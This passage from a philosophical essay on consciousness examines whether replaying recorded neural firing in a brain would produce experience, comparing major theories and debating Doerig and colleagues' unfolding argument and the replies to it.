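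According to higher-order theories, a person consciously sees green only if her brain also represents her as seeing green. Gidon and colleagues again find no obstacle to a conscious replay, because it repeats the higher-order activity along with everything else. But that activity has to be about her seeing, and if it is about her seeing only because the visual activity helps to cause it, blocking the synapses removes that causal connection. Some higher-order theorists don't need the connection, because they allow the higher-order thought to occur even when there is no visual state for it to be about. They still have to decide whether forced firing in the front of the brain is a thought.

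According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals from the eyes through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In experiments that Doerig and colleagues describe, activity in the first visual area of the cortex rose after about a tenth of a second when a figure was visible, but not when another image masked the figure or when the subject was under anaesthesia.

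Gidon and colleagues count Lamme's theory among those that allow even a scattered brain to be conscious. They reason that feedback matters because it makes certain neurons fire, and a replay can make the same neurons fire. Doerig and colleagues instead take Lamme to hold that consciousness depends only on how neurons interact, in which case firing without interaction would not be enough.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes two versions of the theory, which helps to explain the disagreement. In one, recurrence is a property of an abstract algorithm, so an ordinary computer simulating a brain could have it. In the other, the physical parts must actually constrain one another. Both versions require more than the right neurons firing at the right times, so neither fits Gidon and colleagues' verdict well.

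In the physical version, if the synapses still work, feedback reaches the visual cortex during the replay and supplies some of the current that makes neurons there fire. This counts as recurrence unless the feedback must also be able to change what the visual cortex does, which the clamps prevent. Lamme's theory was meant to explain when people see masked pictures, and this distinction doesn't arise in those experiments.

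Two other theories come closer to the idea that firing is enough. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once linked experience to firing in particular groups of neurons, and Gidon and colleagues see no reason why those neurons would need to be connected. Semir Zeki thinks that separate visual areas have their own small consciousnesses, which later combine. On his view, the visual cortex might go on seeing green after the surgeon had removed it.

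### Fields and living tissue

A few researchers think that experience consists in the brain's electromagnetic field. According to Gidon and colleagues, these theories imply that the participant still sees green during the replay, and after the synapses stop working, as long as the relevant field stays the same. Removing the visual cortex would change the shape of the field and so might change her experience. These theories therefore give a principled reason to think that a scattered brain is not conscious.

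However, the field probably would not stay the same for so long. Currents at synapses produce much of the slowly changing field that electrodes on the scalp detect. Blocking the synapses would remove those currents, and the clamps would add currents of their own. A recording that included the field might solve this problem, but the apparatus would then have to reproduce the field as well as the firing. If it could, the neurons might be unnecessary, because a suitable array of transmitters could play back the field without them, and that playback would have experiences.

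John Searle's biological naturalism treats consciousness as a biological process that brains produce through their causal powers. He does not say which powers these are, so Gidon and colleagues can't tell whether or when the participant would lose consciousness on his view. If the relevant power is the way a pulse travels down an axon, she would keep her experience, because forced pulses travel the same way natural ones do. She might lose it if the relevant power is instead the way neurons act on one another.

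The table gives each theory's verdict on whether the person's experience occurs. In the last column, the synapses are working.

| Theory | Film | Live simulation on an ordinary computer | Replay in a machine | Replay in living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | No | No | No | No |
| Global workspace | No | Yes, if the function is enough | Only if a pattern of broadcasting is enough | Only if a pattern of broadcasting is enough |
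| Higher-order | No | Yes, if the function is enough | Only if forced activity can be a thought | Only if forced activity can be a thought |
| Recurrent processing, as an algorithm | No | Yes | No | Only if a run with no alternatives counts as running the algorithm |
| Recurrent processing, as physical structure | No | Probably not | No | Only if feedback need not be able to change anything |
| Electromagnetic field | No | No | No | Yes, while the field is the same |
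| Biological naturalism | No | No | No | Possibly |

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma take a functionalist position that distinguishes simulation from replay more firmly. They had previously identified a system's states by the outputs they would lead to under every possible input, which made a lookup table equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour. They now also consider how changing each internal part would affect the others. A simulation meets this standard if its own physical workings preserve these relations, but matching one recorded run is not enough. Their position differs from integrated information theory mainly over computers. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name a relevant structure that it fails to reproduce, and supporters of integrated information theory think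 they have named one.

Gidon and colleagues ask whether theorists who add a requirement about causation, or about the brain's shape, are only trying to avoid the conclusion that scattered brains could be conscious. That would be a fair complaint if the evidence favoured the view that firing alone is enough, but it doesn't. In every working brain anyone has studied, neurons fire largely because other neurons made them fire, and the experiments behind these theories don't show whether experience goes with the firing or with how it was caused. Saying that firing is enough therefore goes beyond the evidence as much as saying that it isn't.

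### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues object to any theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure, and they mainly target integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. They rely on the fact that a network with loops can be unfolded into one without loops. Suppose two neurons signal back and forth for three steps. An engineer can replace them with three pairs of neurons in a row, each pair passing its signals to the next. A signal that would have returned to the same neuron goes to a new copy of it instead, and the final output is the same.

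Unfolding the actor's brain for her five-minute scene, with one copy per millisecond, would take about 26 quadrillion neurons. Nobody could build this, but Doerig and colleagues need only the mathematical result, and small networks of both kinds already perform the same tasks. Integrated information theory gives a network without loops a φ of zero, however intelligently it behaves. The argument has four premises:

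1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ultimately checks against what people report.
2. For any network with loops, there is one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it looks at their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some internal process is a sign of consciousness, because they are trying to find out which processes produce it.

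If a surgeon replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an unfolded implant, the rest of her brain would get the same signals as before, so she would still say that she enjoys the sound of the rain. If a causal-structure theorist accepts that she hears it, the theory is false, and if the theorist denies it, no experiment could support the denial. Doerig and colleagues also describe networks that would report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, they were smelling ham.

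People who deny that consciousness consists in feedback loops can still explain why φ seems to be higher in people who are awake than in people who are deeply asleep. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and loops let it do a lot with few neurons. On this explanation, loops accompany consciousness in humans because they accompany efficient processing.

*What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* with many authors, argues more broadly that the core claims of integrated information theory are untestable even in principle.

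Albantakis, who helped to develop the theory, replies that we already know experience is present in one case, our own. A healthy adult's reports count as evidence because she has the experiences she is reporting. An unfolded system might make the same reports without having any experiences, so its reports can't refute a theory that fits the human evidence. Defenders of the unfolding argument answer that scientists can study other people's experience only through their reports and brain activity. Both points seem right. Albantakis shows that identical reports needn't have equal weight, but we need either a theory of consciousness or a judgement about which systems are enough like us to decide whose reports to trust.

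In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) object that the argument would rule out functionalism too and leave only behaviourism. Functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, and two systems can behave identically while differing in those relations. The argument would dismiss that difference as unscientific because it doesn't affect behaviour. Yet anyone who denies that Block's machine full of stored conversations thinks is already relying on a difference inside the machine.

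This is a strong reply, though Doerig and colleagues could say that a functionalist theory needs only an abstract function, which unfolding preserves. They describe a workspace without loops, in which each layer copies information to the next and other networks can read from any layer. But a lookup table has no such layers. Once they use internal organisation to distinguish the unfolded workspace from the table, they have to explain why a theory may depend on layers but not on loops.

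Another reply concerns learning. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) cites a caveat from Vikas O'Reilly-Shah, Alessandro Selvitella and Aaron Schurger, who coauthored the original unfolding argument, about plasticity, the way connections change with use. Unfolding turns one synapse into many copies, and if the original changes while the brain is working, later copies have to reflect what happened at earlier ones. This may not defeat the argument completely, because over a fixed period even a learner's responses depend only on its starting state and everything it has received so far, and a large enough network without loops could presumably reproduce them.

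### Testing a replay

An unfolded brain has a different structure but keeps all the original brain's responses, while a replay in living neurons keeps the structure and the firing but loses the responses. If someone shows red to an unfolded brain, it reports red, while the replayed participant still presses her button for green. Doerig and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't support the claim that a replay is conscious, because they want theories to describe consciousness by what it does, and a brain under replay does very little of what it did before.

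The argument's point about evidence does apply here, because the participant presses her button whether or not she sees anything. Gidon and colleagues call their experiment a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether firing or causation is the basis of consciousness, but it could be decisive only if we had another way to tell what she experienced.

Releasing the clamps halfway through wouldn't show whether she had any experience while they were on. Suppose her synapses have been working and every cell is in the state it would have reached naturally. Once free, she would say she had been seeing green all along, even if her experience had begun only at her release, because her brain would hold the same traces of the preceding seconds either way.

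*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) extends this to the participant herself, claiming that no first-person experiment could show whether natural or artificial inputs were producing her neural states. That is plausible if she has experiences during the replay, but without them she has no first-person perspective from which to run an experiment. Her inability to find a difference is therefore no evidence that the replay produces experiences.

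Supporters of integrated information theory predict that, in ordinary people, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could have fired, and that changing the connections in the right part of the brain changes experience even if its activity stays the same. Albantakis reports that researchers are testing the first prediction and that the second can be tested too. But a strict test, with no change in activity anywhere, faces the same problem as a replay. A person can report a difference only if some neuron that controls her speech or her hand fires differently. So researchers can only look for cases in which activity stays the same in the region that supposedly supports the experience but changes elsewhere when she describes it.

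Usher and colleagues recommend developing theories on humans first, using brain activity and first-person experience as well as behaviour, before applying them to very different systems. A replayed human brain is an odd case because it has the same cells as a normal brain and, for five minutes, the same firing. A theory that had succeeded with sleep, anaesthesia, brain damage and artificial sight would deserve some trust about replay. But two theories could do equally well in all those cases and differ only over whether neurons have to act on one another. The choice between them would then depend on which better explained experience in ordinary brains.
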